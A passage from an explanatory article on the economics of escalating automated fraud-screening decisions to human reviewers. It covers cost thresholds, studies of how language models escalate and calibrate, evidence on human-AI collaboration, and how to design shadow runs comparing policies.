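| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

Model size doesn't explain the differences in how readily models escalate. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that swapped one of these GPT models for the other and kept the same prompt would change its escalation policy, perhaps without noticing. The thresholds are rough summaries because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose, which a straight line can't show.

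The researchers also removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint, they took its estimate to be the hinted accuracy at which it had also escalated 30%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and case type (201 of 304). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. The method assumes that a model's own uncertainty affects escalation in the same way as a percentage in the prompt, which may not be true.

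Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. With a correct cutoff of 75%, a model that overestimated its accuracy by 27 points would act on cases where it was only 48% accurate.

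DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two models towards a chosen cutoff. They set the cost of an error at four times the cost of an escalation, which makes the right cutoff 75%, and measured how often each model made the lower-cost choice. Some prompts stated the cost ratio, some let the model reason longer before answering, and some did both.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
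| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The paper's introduction claims that stating the costs has no effect on its own. This roughly fits Qwen3.5-9B but not GPT-5-mini, which improved by 11 points. More reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, because its predictions became more accurate but it also escalated less. Both models did best with stated costs and more reasoning together, although even GPT-5-mini made the costlier choice in about one case in eight. The scores without a stated cost ratio are weak evidence of competence, because the models couldn't know which cutoff the researchers wanted.

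Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. Afterwards it made the right choice in at least 98.3% of cases on every task and with every wording of the costs. It scored 100% on the film task, which was not part of the training.

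However, the hint already contained the accuracy. When the researchers removed it, the model's score on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the right cutoff falls at the edge of that range, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. Training taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy. The payment company can apply the rule in one line of code, so a model trained this way would solve only the easier part of its problem.

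### Stated probabilities and actions

A language model's decisions may not follow from the probabilities it gives. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), using three small models from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5. They turned records from 20 public datasets into 200 short written cases in areas such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. For each case, they asked the model for the probability of an event without mentioning any decision, and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence with the costs of two possible errors, and asked for both a probability and a choice between acting and holding back.

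The right choice depends on a single cutoff, like policy A's. In one of the five cost pairs, wrongly holding back cost ten times as much as wrongly acting. If acting means blocking a payment, this is the payment company's ratio, and the cutoff is again 1/11. The models could not escalate in this part of the study.

When the models were asked to answer without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted its stated probability, compared with half for random choices. Larger models were barely better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate to between 5% and 8% for the three best models, but it was still between 15% and 50% for the smaller ones.

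Mentioning the costs also changed the models' probability estimates, although the evidence was the same. After allowing for random variation between answers, the researchers estimated a typical shift of 16 to 24 percentage points when models answered directly. A shift of that size would make the payment company's cutoffs useless. A payment with p = 1% should go straight through, but with an estimate of 17%, policy A would block it and policy B would send it to an analyst.

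Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to keep their original probabilities and choose the action that followed from them. Training on worked calculations cut contradictions to below 2% in the three best models when the costs were described in a familiar way. For kinds of description missing from the training, such as bets or insurance, three of the six models did worse than they had with step-by-step prompting and no training, so their use of the rule still depended partly on how the question was worded.

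The researchers also tested whether models detected when a prompt left out a cost needed for the decision. In half the cases, they replaced one or both error costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The right response was to give a probability, identify what was missing and make no decision. Untrained models that answered directly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six did so in at least 93%, but they still made many mistakes on cases with complete information. Overall accuracy rose to between 88% and 99% for five of the six when one trained model checked for missing costs and another made the decision.

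These results come from small models, and the researchers cite earlier work in which frontier models were fairly coherent. The results still give the payment company a reason to ask a language model only for p, without mentioning the stakes, and to apply the cutoffs in ordinary software. This would prevent contradictions between the probability and the action, but it wouldn't make the probability accurate. A model that gave every payment p = 1% and approved them all would be perfectly coherent but would let through all 195 frauds.

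## When the reviewer can be wrong: conditions for full automation

Because the payment company's analyst makes mistakes, escalating a payment costs $24 on average if it is fraudulent and $5 if it is legitimate. The expected cost of an escalation is therefore

r + pβF + (1 − p)αG

where pβ is the chance that the payment is fraudulent and she approves it, and (1 − p)α is the chance that it is legitimate and she blocks it. With the example's figures, this comes to $5 + $19p. A payment with p = 5% costs $5.95 to escalate, compared with $10 to approve and $19 to block.

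Escalating is cheaper than approving if this expression is less than pF, and cheaper than blocking if it is less than (1 − p)G. Solving both inequalities for p gives the escalation band:

(r + αG) / ((1 − β)F + αG) < p < ((1 − α)G − r) / ((1 − α)G + βF)

The lower limit is $5/$181, or 2.8%, and the upper limit is $15/$39, or 38.5%. These are policy B's cutoffs. An analyst who was always right would be worth consulting from 2% to 80%. Mistakes lower the upper limit much more than they raise the lower one, because a payment near the upper limit has a high chance of being a fraud that she might miss, at a cost of $200. A payment with a 50% chance of being fraudulent costs $14.50 to escalate and $10 to block, so the company should block it.

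Doctors use the same calculation to decide when to order a test. Without a test, a doctor treats if the probability of disease is above a single threshold. When an imperfect test is available, there are two thresholds, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023) credits to Pauker and Kassirer. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. The formulas in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025) are the same as those for the escalation band, with the test's sensitivity replacing 1 − β, its specificity replacing 1 − α, and its cost plus any harm to the patient replacing r.

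### The most a review can be worth

If r is high enough, the band is empty and full automation is the cheapest policy for every payment. We can find this threshold for r by comparing the expected cost of escalation with that of the cheaper automated action. The cheaper action's expected cost rises linearly from zero at p = 0 to FG/(F + G) at policy A's cutoff, p = G/(F + G), then falls linearly to zero at p = 1. The expected cost of escalation is linear in p over the whole range.

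The saving from a review is the first cost minus the second, so it is a straight line on each side of A's cutoff. At p = 0 the saving is −(r + αG), and at p = 1 it is −(r + βF), so a review loses money at both ends. If a review doesn't save money at the cutoff either, it cannot save money anywhere, because a straight line never rises above the higher of its end points.

At the cutoff, pF and (1 − p)G both equal FG/(F + G). The reviewer's expected mistakes therefore cost (α + β)FG/(F + G), and a review saves nothing if

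r ≥ (1 − α − β)FG/(F + G)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.85 × $18.18 = $15.45. Like the $18.18 limit for an accurate reviewer, this limit applies only to the most doubtful payment.

The table shows the band and the ceiling for four analysts, with F = $200, G = $20 and r = $4.

| Miss rate β | False-alarm rate α | Escalation band | Ceiling on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% to 80.0% | $18.18 |
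| 10% | 5% | 2.8% to 38.5% | $15.45 |
| 30% | 15% | 4.9% to 16.9% | $10.00 |
| 50% | 30% | Empty | $3.64 |

The last analyst does better than guessing, since she blocks half of the frauds and only 30% of the legitimate payments, but she still isn't worth $4 on any payment. If α and β add up to 100%, the reviewer blocks frauds and legitimate payments at the same rate, and the company shouldn't use her even if she works for free.

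Full automation can be best even when reviews are cheap. If the system became good enough to score every payment below 2.8% or above 38.5%, no payment would fall in the band that policy B escalates.

### Testing the premises

In the proof, α and β are constant, but the analyst may make more mistakes on payments that are hard for the system to classify. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants who didn't see the machine's assessment seemed to do slightly better on statements about which the machine was confident. The payment company should therefore measure the analyst's error rates on payments inside the band. If it tested her on a sample of all payments, it might record 10% and 5% when her rates on escalated payments were 30% and 15%. It would then escalate many payments that it should approve or block automatically.

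Constant rates also imply that the analyst ignores p. Even if reviews were free, escalating a payment with p = 50% would cost $10.50 in expected mistakes, more than the $10 cost of blocking it. An analyst who knew p and weighed it properly would block more readily at 50% than at 5%. Her mistakes would never cost more on average than the best automated action, and the band would be at least as wide as the formula gives.

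A reviewer with good overall accuracy isn't useful if she only repeats the system's decisions. Suppose an analyst sees the same data as the system and makes the same decisions as policy A. Over the whole batch, she approves 70 of the 195 frauds (36%) and blocks 375 of the 9,805 legitimate payments (3.8%). With these rates, the formula gives a ceiling of about $11 per review. The true value is zero, because the system would make the same decisions without her. The formula fails because her error rates depend on p. At p = 5%, for example, she approves everything, so β is 100% and α is zero.

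A reviewer is worth paying only if they have evidence that the system lacks, perhaps from a phone call to the customer, or make better use of the evidence that both have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much independent evidence can add. In its example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%.

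The ceiling also assumes that the company acts on the right p. Suppose a new type of fraud appears, and 30% of the payments in some group are fraudulent, but the system assigns them all p = 5%. Policy A approves them at an expected cost of $60 each. The analyst's mistakes would cost $6.70, so a review would be worth up to $53.30, far more than the $15.45 ceiling. Most of this value comes from making up for the bad score, because with the correct p the system would block these payments at an expected cost of $14 each, and a review would be worth at most $7.30.

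Recalibration on past cases can fix some errors in p. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. But recalibration would not help with a type of fraud too new to appear in past payments.

Finally, the proof assumes that the system can block a payment on its own. If a regulator forbids this, the company can only approve or review each payment, and it should send every payment with p above 2.8% to the analyst. The ceiling on r rises to (1 − β)F, or $180, the amount a review saves, before its own cost, when the payment is certain to be fraudulent.

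### When one mistake would be catastrophic

Suppose a missed fraud costs $1,000,000 and nothing else in the example changes. As with an accurate reviewer, the ceiling on r is still low, at about $17, because blocking a payment costs $20 or less. The escalation band moves to between about 0.0006% and 0.015%, so automated blocking costs less than review once the chance of fraud is above roughly 1 in 6,700.

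At p = 5%, approving a payment costs $50,000 on average and blocking it costs $19. Escalating it costs about $5,005, almost all of it from the one fraud in ten that the analyst misses. If she were always right, the company should consult her up to p = 80%, however much a fraud costs. Because she misses some, escalating becomes more expensive as the cost of a fraud rises, and blocking the payment avoids that expense.

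Treating malaria involves a similar choice. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (2013) notes that the disease can kill young children, while an effective treatment is fairly cheap. Where malaria is common and no test is available, a fever alone is therefore enough reason to treat a child. A rapid test also costs money, so it is worth using only if the result could change the decision. Treating the child is like blocking a payment, since both are cheap ways to avoid a disaster.

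The argument for blocking fails if wrongful refusals are expensive. Of the 8,900 payments that A and B both approve in the original example, 0.5% are fraudulent. A company that knew only this average would have to block them all if each fraud cost $1,000,000. According to the cost table, blocking the entire batch would cost $196,100. If the analyst checked every payment instead, she would let through about 20 frauds, at a cost of $19.5 million. But a payment company that refused every customer would go out of business, so a wrongful refusal would cost far more than the assumed $20. At p = 0.5% and $1,000,000 per fraud, review becomes cheaper than blocking if a wrongful refusal costs more than about $533.

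In some settings, neither automated action is safe. Suppose a hospital's monitoring system flags a possible fatal overdose from an infusion pump. Leaving the pump on might kill the patient, but so might stopping a drug the patient needs. If either mistake costs $1,000,000 and a nurse has the same error rates as the fraud analyst, a review is worth up to $425,000. A $4 review is worthwhile when the probability of an overdose is between 5.3% and 90.5%. Below 5.3%, the nurse would do more harm by stopping the drug unnecessarily than she would prevent by catching overdoses.

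These cases differ in the cost of the less costly mistake. The ceiling on r is always between (1 − α − β)/2 and (1 − α − β) times that cost. A costly mistake therefore justifies an expensive review only when the other mistake is costly too.

### How much people add to a machine's decisions

To apply these conditions, an organisation needs to know how accurate people are on cases where the machine's prediction is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues measure this with a function V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the machine's calibrated probability, x, that it is true. The machine alone would choose the more likely answer and be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. If only accuracy matters, a person should decide when V(x) is higher than max{x, 1 − x}, and the machine should decide otherwise.

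The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x, not on the policy or how it presents the information. If this holds, one experiment is enough to predict the accuracy of many policies. The researchers ran a second experiment to check the predictions.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They saw GPT-4o's assessment, could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct classification. They were right 73.5% of the time, while GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But their relative accuracy depended on how certain GPT-4o was. When it put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

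The result at 50% gives a ceiling on the review cost. A person is 12 percentage points more accurate than the machine there, so a review is worth at most about $2.40 if every error costs $20. The general formula gives the same figure when F = G = $20 and the error rates add up to 76%.

In the second stage, in September 2024, new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies. Two policies let the machine decide the statements it was confident about. The "stoplight" policy left every decision to people but showed them only one of three broad assessments.

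| Policy | First-stage figure | Second-stage accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases; people see its assessment on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases; people don't see its assessment on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything with a stoplight signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the full assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
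| People decide everything without an assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The first-stage figures are predictions, except for the policy that participants used in that stage. The predictions ranked the policies correctly in every comparison where the researchers expected a clear difference. The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points. Having people decide everything with the machine's help was about a point less accurate than full automation.

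The study recorded how long participants took but did not put a price on their time. Under the best policy, people spent about 20 seconds per statement, averaged over all statements, including those the machine decided. For 1,000 statements, that is about 5.6 hours of work for 16 more correct answers than full automation, or 21 minutes each. At $20 an hour, the policy beats full automation only if an error costs more than about $7. Escalating a narrower band of statements would use the time better, because people add the most when the machine's estimate is near 50%.

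### A better machine leaves less for people to do

Agarwal and colleagues produced their estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by combining the original V with Sol's web-assisted assessments of 5,000 of the statements. The table compares the results with those for GPT-4o on the same statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
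| Best mixed policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best mixed policy improves on full automation by 2.3 points with GPT-4o but by only 0.4 points with Sol, before rounding. Sol's output is uncertain for far fewer statements, and most of those still sent to people are near the edge of the band, where people are barely more accurate than Sol. Each additional correct answer takes about 20 reviews with GPT-4o and about 35 with Sol. If a review costs more than about 1/35 as much as an error, full automation with Sol is better than this mixed policy, though escalating only the most doubtful statements might still be worthwhile. Having people decide everything would reduce accuracy by more than three points.

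Even the small gain with Sol may be overestimated. The people in the experiment could search the web but GPT-4o could not, so part of their advantage may have come from searching. Sol can search too, so people may add less to its doubtful statements than V implies. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

Professional fact-checkers might add more than these participants, who were members of the public and typically spent less than a minute on each statement. A company with expert reviewers would need to measure V for its own staff.

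### Why a person with more information can do worse

If reviews are free, a perfectly rational reviewer who sees the machine's assessment should never make decisions worse on average, because she can follow the machine unless her own evidence gives her a good enough reason not to. Amin and colleagues start from this point to model when an AI system should nevertheless decide alone.

In the model, a person and an AI system each draw on part of a common pool of evidence to estimate an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person combines the AI's estimate with her own as if the two were independent. If both rely on the same blood test, for example, she counts that test twice. Economists call this correlation neglect.

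The model measures the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The average squared errors are then:

- Person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- Person who sees the AI's estimate and neglects the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

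Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, τ_A is 1.6 and the overlap is one half. The average squared error is 0.500 for the person alone and 0.385 for the AI alone. The person could use the AI's estimate to reduce her error to 0.375, slightly lower than the AI's, if she allowed correctly for the overlap. Because she double-counts the shared evidence, her error is 0.401, which is higher than the AI's alone.

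When the overlap is below one half, the AI's estimate always improves the person's decisions, although a strong enough AI still does better alone. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because it adds little new evidence and she counts much of the old evidence twice. If τ₀ and τ_H are equal and the overlap is above 75%, the person with AI help never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

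Amin and colleagues conclude that automation becomes inevitable as AI improves, unless people learn to use AI better, and that automation's advantage comes "entirely from behavioral misspecification". Both claims depend on the model's assumptions. An AI system can use only the evidence available to it, so it may never outperform a person who has enough evidence that the AI lacks. The model also leaves out the cost of the person's time, and it isn't worth paying even a perfect fraud analyst $4 to review a payment with p below 2%.

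Correlation neglect doesn't seem to explain much of what happened in the fact-checking experiment. Agarwal and colleagues found only weak correlations between people's unaided assessments and the machine's, 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The main problem was that participants trusted their own evidence too much. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that ideal use of the evidence would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points, and that correcting overconfidence alone would have raised it by 1.7. Correcting people's tendency to give the machine too little weight would have added only 0.1.

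### Evidence from many experiments

Before generative AI came into wide use, most experiments on people and AI tested other kinds of system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered small.

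Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI help, so the AI would have done better alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

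These averages are weak evidence about escalation because the studies mostly tested AI advice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss.

Participants also had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People working with AI did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone with this feedback and 0.17 worse without it, though neither figure was clearly different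 from zero. The contrast was stronger when the AI explained its answers. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the contrast.

In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants still gave their own evidence too much weight even though they were shown the right answer after every statement. Thirty or forty statements may be too few for people to learn from, and a fraud analyst who sees thousands of payments might improve more.

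The pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

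Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different subtasks. This is encouraging for escalation, which also divides the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because the studies differed in many other ways. Their checks of the AI agents covered only 30 papers at each stage. Most of the 1,955 results they collected compare people working with AI to people working alone and include no comparison with AI alone, so a company cannot use them to choose between escalation and full automation.

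## Running both policies on the same cases

Few published experiments compare escalation with full automation, so the payment company has to compare them on its own payments. A shadow run lets it do this while customers experience only one of the two policies.

### Setting up a shadow run

The company first freezes both policies, keeping the model version, the cutoffs, the instructions to reviewers and any prompt unchanged until the run ends. Otherwise the log mixes decisions from several policies. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that allows an AI agent's proposed actions, refuses them or sends them to a person. The software stamps each decision with a hash of the current rules, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The payment company could log a similar hash to confirm that every decision came from the same version of A or B.

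Both policies then get each payment at the same moment, with the same data. If A scored a payment at noon and B scored it overnight, the customer might report a stolen card in between, and B would seem better only because it had later information. Since A and B use the same p, the company can calculate it once and pass it to both rules. This also avoids a problem with language models, which may give two different answers to the same question.

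The shadow policy's decisions must not affect anything outside the log. In *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, Fareed (2026) considers a related problem, in which software starts a task on a guess about its input and discards the result if the guess was wrong. Fareed allows this only if the task has no outside effects, if a corrected rerun would overwrite them, or if the software can hold them back until it has checked the guess. Charging a card immediately meets none of these conditions. A shadow run is not followed by a corrected rerun, so the company should let the shadow policy read data and calculate, and hold back all its other actions. It should hold back even the addition of a card to a list of suspicious cards if the live policy also reads that list, because the addition would change live decisions.

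People can also carry effects from one policy to the other, for instance by acting on predictions they have seen. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month test on 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. To keep the predictions from influencing care, the hospital stored them where clinicians couldn't see them.

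For each payment, the log must include the time, the amount, the probability p, both policies' actions and the version of each policy. If an analyst looks at the payment, it must also include her decision and how long she took. Recording p lets the company work out later what actions other cutoffs would have led to.

Before anyone reads the log, the company writes down which payments count in the comparison, how it will verify outcomes, and what saving would justify a switch. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, argues for this because the people who decide whether a new tool is ready are often the people who built it. They may want to see it in use, or they may hold back a useful tool for fear of false alarms, and choosing the rules in advance makes either motive less likely to affect the decision.

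### Which policy should be live?

The company can run either policy live with the other in shadow, or keep an existing process live and run both in shadow.

| Live | In shadow | Extra reviews for the run | Whose mistakes reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | None | B's |
| A | B | 1,000, costing $4,000 | A's |
| Existing process | A and B | None if analysts already check every payment, otherwise 1,000 | The existing process's |

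Comparing the two policies takes the least extra work when B runs live. Analysts are already deciding the escalated payments, and the system needs almost no extra computation to work out what A would have done.

When A is live, the company can tell from the log which payments B would escalate, but not what an analyst would have decided. To find out, it has to pay analysts to decide payments that A has already approved or blocked. If $4,000 for all 1,000 payments is too much, it can send them a random 200 for $800, but the estimate will be less precise.

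An analyst may also take less care if she knows that nothing depends on her decision. She should not see what A decided, but this is hard to hide if her normal work includes phoning the customer, who will know whether the payment went through. No customer is waiting for her decision, so the run measures the labour in r but not the cost of delay.

Keeping an existing process live suits a company that has adopted neither policy. If its analysts now check every payment, their decisions on the 1,000 payments in the band can stand in, imperfectly, for those of B's reviewers. About 2% of the payments the analysts see now are fraudulent, compared with 8% of those B would send them, and people may become more or less suspicious as fraud becomes more common. If the existing process is an old automated rule, the company has to pay for shadow reviews.

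### Replay, limited release and random assignment

Replay, which runs a new policy on old cases, is quick and can catch gross errors before a shadow run begins. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running stored cases through a new set of rules and listing those that the rules would newly allow, refuse or send to review. The payment company could use such a list to estimate how many escalations to expect. But its old records contain an analyst's decision only for payments that somebody reviewed at the time, and the old payments may no longer be typical. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that, for medical images, data from a shadow run reflect the current mix of patients, the way staff now take the images and the surrounding workflow, all of which older data may miss.

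In a limited release, or canary release, a new policy goes live for a small share of cases. If B handles 2% of payments, the company sees how customers react to being reviewed, which it can't learn from a shadow run. However, B's mistakes also affect those payments. Fareed orders the three stages by increasing exposure, from replay to shadow run to canary release.

A randomised split assigns each payment to A or B at random and carries out that policy's decision. Like a limited release, it measures real consequences, and the random assignment makes the two groups of payments alike on average. It is less efficient than a shadow run for comparing errors, because each payment goes through only one policy. If the company splits its 10,000 payments in half, the expected saving from B on its 5,000 payments is $2,690. But if 26 of the 45 frauds that both policies miss fall in one half and 19 in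 the other, they create a $1,400 difference unrelated to escalation. In a shadow run, those frauds add the same cost to both policies.

The designs therefore work best in sequence. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials of medical AI are expensive, and recommends two cheaper methods for choosing a system worth testing in one. One is a silent trial, the medical name for a shadow run. The other is off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how patients would have fared under different decisions.

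### Where the cost difference comes from

A and B take the same action on every payment that B doesn't escalate, so their costs on those payments cancel. The company needs only the escalated payments to calculate the saving.

Let n be the number of escalated payments. Among these payments, let u_A and u_R be the numbers of frauds that policy A and the reviewer approve, and let v_A and v_R be the numbers of legitimate payments that each of them blocks. Then

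cost of A − cost of B = (u_A − u_R)F + (v_A − v_R)G − nr

If the result is positive, escalation saves money. Of the 1,000 payments that B escalates, A approves 25 frauds and blocks 345 legitimate payments. The analyst approves 8 frauds and blocks 46 legitimate payments. The saving is

17F + 299G − 1,000r = $3,400 + $5,980 − $4,000 = $5,380

To calculate it, the company needs verified outcomes only for the 1,000 escalated payments, not for the other 9,000, even though those include 45 missed frauds that cost $9,000.

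It doesn't need to verify all 1,000 payments, because outcomes affect the saving only for the 385 or so on which the analyst and A disagree. When they agree, as they do on about 615, escalating the payment costs exactly $4 more than not escalating it, whether or not the payment is fraudulent. Verifying some of these is still useful for measuring the analyst's error rates, because a fraud that both she and A approve counts towards β but not towards the saving.

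The identity holds only if the decision on one payment doesn't change the cost of another. This condition may fail in live use, for example if fraudsters learn which payments get reviewed.

The totals require the outcome of every payment in the batch. The table adds a third policy, in which analysts with the same error rates check every payment.

| | A: full automation | B: escalation | Review everything |
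|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | $0 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Frauds approved | 70, costing $14,000 | 53, costing $10,600 | 19.5, costing $3,900 |
| Legitimate payments blocked | 375, costing $7,500 | 76, costing $1,520 | about 490, costing $9,805 |
| Total | $21,500 | $16,120 | $53,705 |

Reviewing everything catches the most fraud but costs more than three times as much as B. It also blocks more legitimate customers than A, because analysts wrongly block 5% of the thousands of payments that the system would have correctly approved. Even if reviews were free, reviewing everything would cost $13,705, compared with $12,120 for B.

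### Keeping counts separate from prices

The company should store the counts 17, 299 and 1,000, not just the $5,380, so that if someone later disputes a price, it can recalculate the saving without repeating the run. For instance, including the $300 that each fraud might cost an unreimbursed customer raises F to $500 and the saving to $10,480. If instead a review turns out to cost $6, the saving falls from $5,380 to $3,380. When the loss depends on the size of the payment, the company also needs to store the individual amounts.

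Changing the prices in this way re-evaluates A and B exactly as they ran, but doesn't show whether either is still the best policy of its kind. Suppose a false block costs only $5. By the formula, B then saves $895 compared with A. But A's cutoff of 1/11 made sense when a false block cost $20. At $5, the system should block any payment with p above about 2.4%, which includes every payment in B's band. Blocking all 1,000 of those payments would cost $4,600, because 920 are legitimate, while B's reviews and reviewers' mistakes would cost $5,830. Full automation with the right cutoff would therefore cost less than B, although A as it ran costs more.

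### Beating one escalation rule is not beating them all

At current error costs, A and B cost the same when 1,000r equals $9,380, so the break-even review cost is $9.38. If reviews cost more than that, A is cheaper than B, but another escalation rule may still be cheaper than both.

Suppose the company reviews only the 400 payments in B's band that A would block, and leaves A to approve the other 600. If the analyst's error rates are the same in both groups, she would clear about 328 of the 345 legitimate payments but let through five or six of the 55 frauds. Before the cost of review, this saves $5,455, or $13.64 per payment reviewed.

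| Escalation rule | Payments reviewed | Break-even review cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | $0.78 |
| Policy B | 1,000 | $9.38 |
| Review only the 400 that A would block | 400 | $13.64 |
| Any rule | Varies | At most $15.45 |

If a review costs $10, A is $620 cheaper than B. A manager who compared only these two would drop escalation altogether and give up the $1,455 she could save by reviewing the 400 payments and approving the rest automatically. Comparing A only with reviewing everything would be a worse mistake, since full automation is cheaper than that policy at almost any realistic wage.

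The $9.38 comes from counting what happened to particular payments, while the $15.45 is a theoretical ceiling for the most doubtful payment and depends on assumptions about p and the analyst. Between the two figures, the answer depends on whether enough payments have p close to 1/11.

The company can use its log to look for a better rule. To test a band narrower than B's, it keeps the analyst's decisions on payments inside the band and uses A's decisions on the rest. It can't test a wider band this way, because nobody reviewed the extra payments. So a company that doesn't know where its band should be may want to escalate more during the run than it expects to later. It should then test the chosen band on new payments, because the band that does best on a single batch has usually done so partly by luck.

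### When the model or prompt also changes

Companies often change several things at once. If B uses a newer model than A, the two policies may treat some payments differently even though neither sends them to a person. For example, the new model might approve 150 payments that the old one blocks. The costs of those payments no longer cancel, so the company also has to verify their outcomes.

When B uses a new model and A uses the old one, the company also can't tell how much of the saving comes from escalation. Suppose B costs $7,000 less than A. The company can separate the two effects by adding a third policy in shadow, A′, which uses the new model to decide every payment alone. If A′ costs $3,000 less than A, the new model accounts for $3,000 of the saving and escalation for the other $4,000. The identity holds again for A′ and B, as long as they use the same scores and take the same action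 on every payment that B doesn't escalate. Without A′, the company might keep paying reviewers for a saving that came from the model.

Even with the same language model, the policies can differ in this way. A prompt that offers the option of escalating may change the model's answers on cases it doesn't escalate, much as mentioning costs changed the estimates in Yamin and colleagues' tests. Using one fixed prompt to get p for both policies avoids the problem.

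### What shadow stages have caught

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested shadow runs on software upgrades for a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each upgrade first went through compatibility checks and a sandbox, an isolated environment with set tasks and deliberate disturbances. It then ran in shadow beside the current version.

In an average run of the experiment, the sandbox detected 24 cases of behaviour drifting towards the limits of the robot's safety policy, 18 stalls and 6 cases in which the robot could no longer recover from failure. The shadow stage found another 17 cases of drift and 8 of unstable retrying, which the sandbox missed entirely because it appeared only under live timing. The shadow stage supplied 40% of all detections.

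The stage mattered less for deciding which upgrades to accept than that figure suggests. Qin and colleagues calculated that without it, the share of faulty upgrades caught would fall from 75% to 67% and the rate of unsafe activations would rise from zero to 6%. The effect is smaller than 40% because one bad upgrade can set off several detections, and other stages may catch it too. The researchers worked out most of this from records of the full process and reran only part of it as a check. They built the faulty upgrades themselves and simulated the "live" tasks, so neither figure predicts how many faults a company would find.

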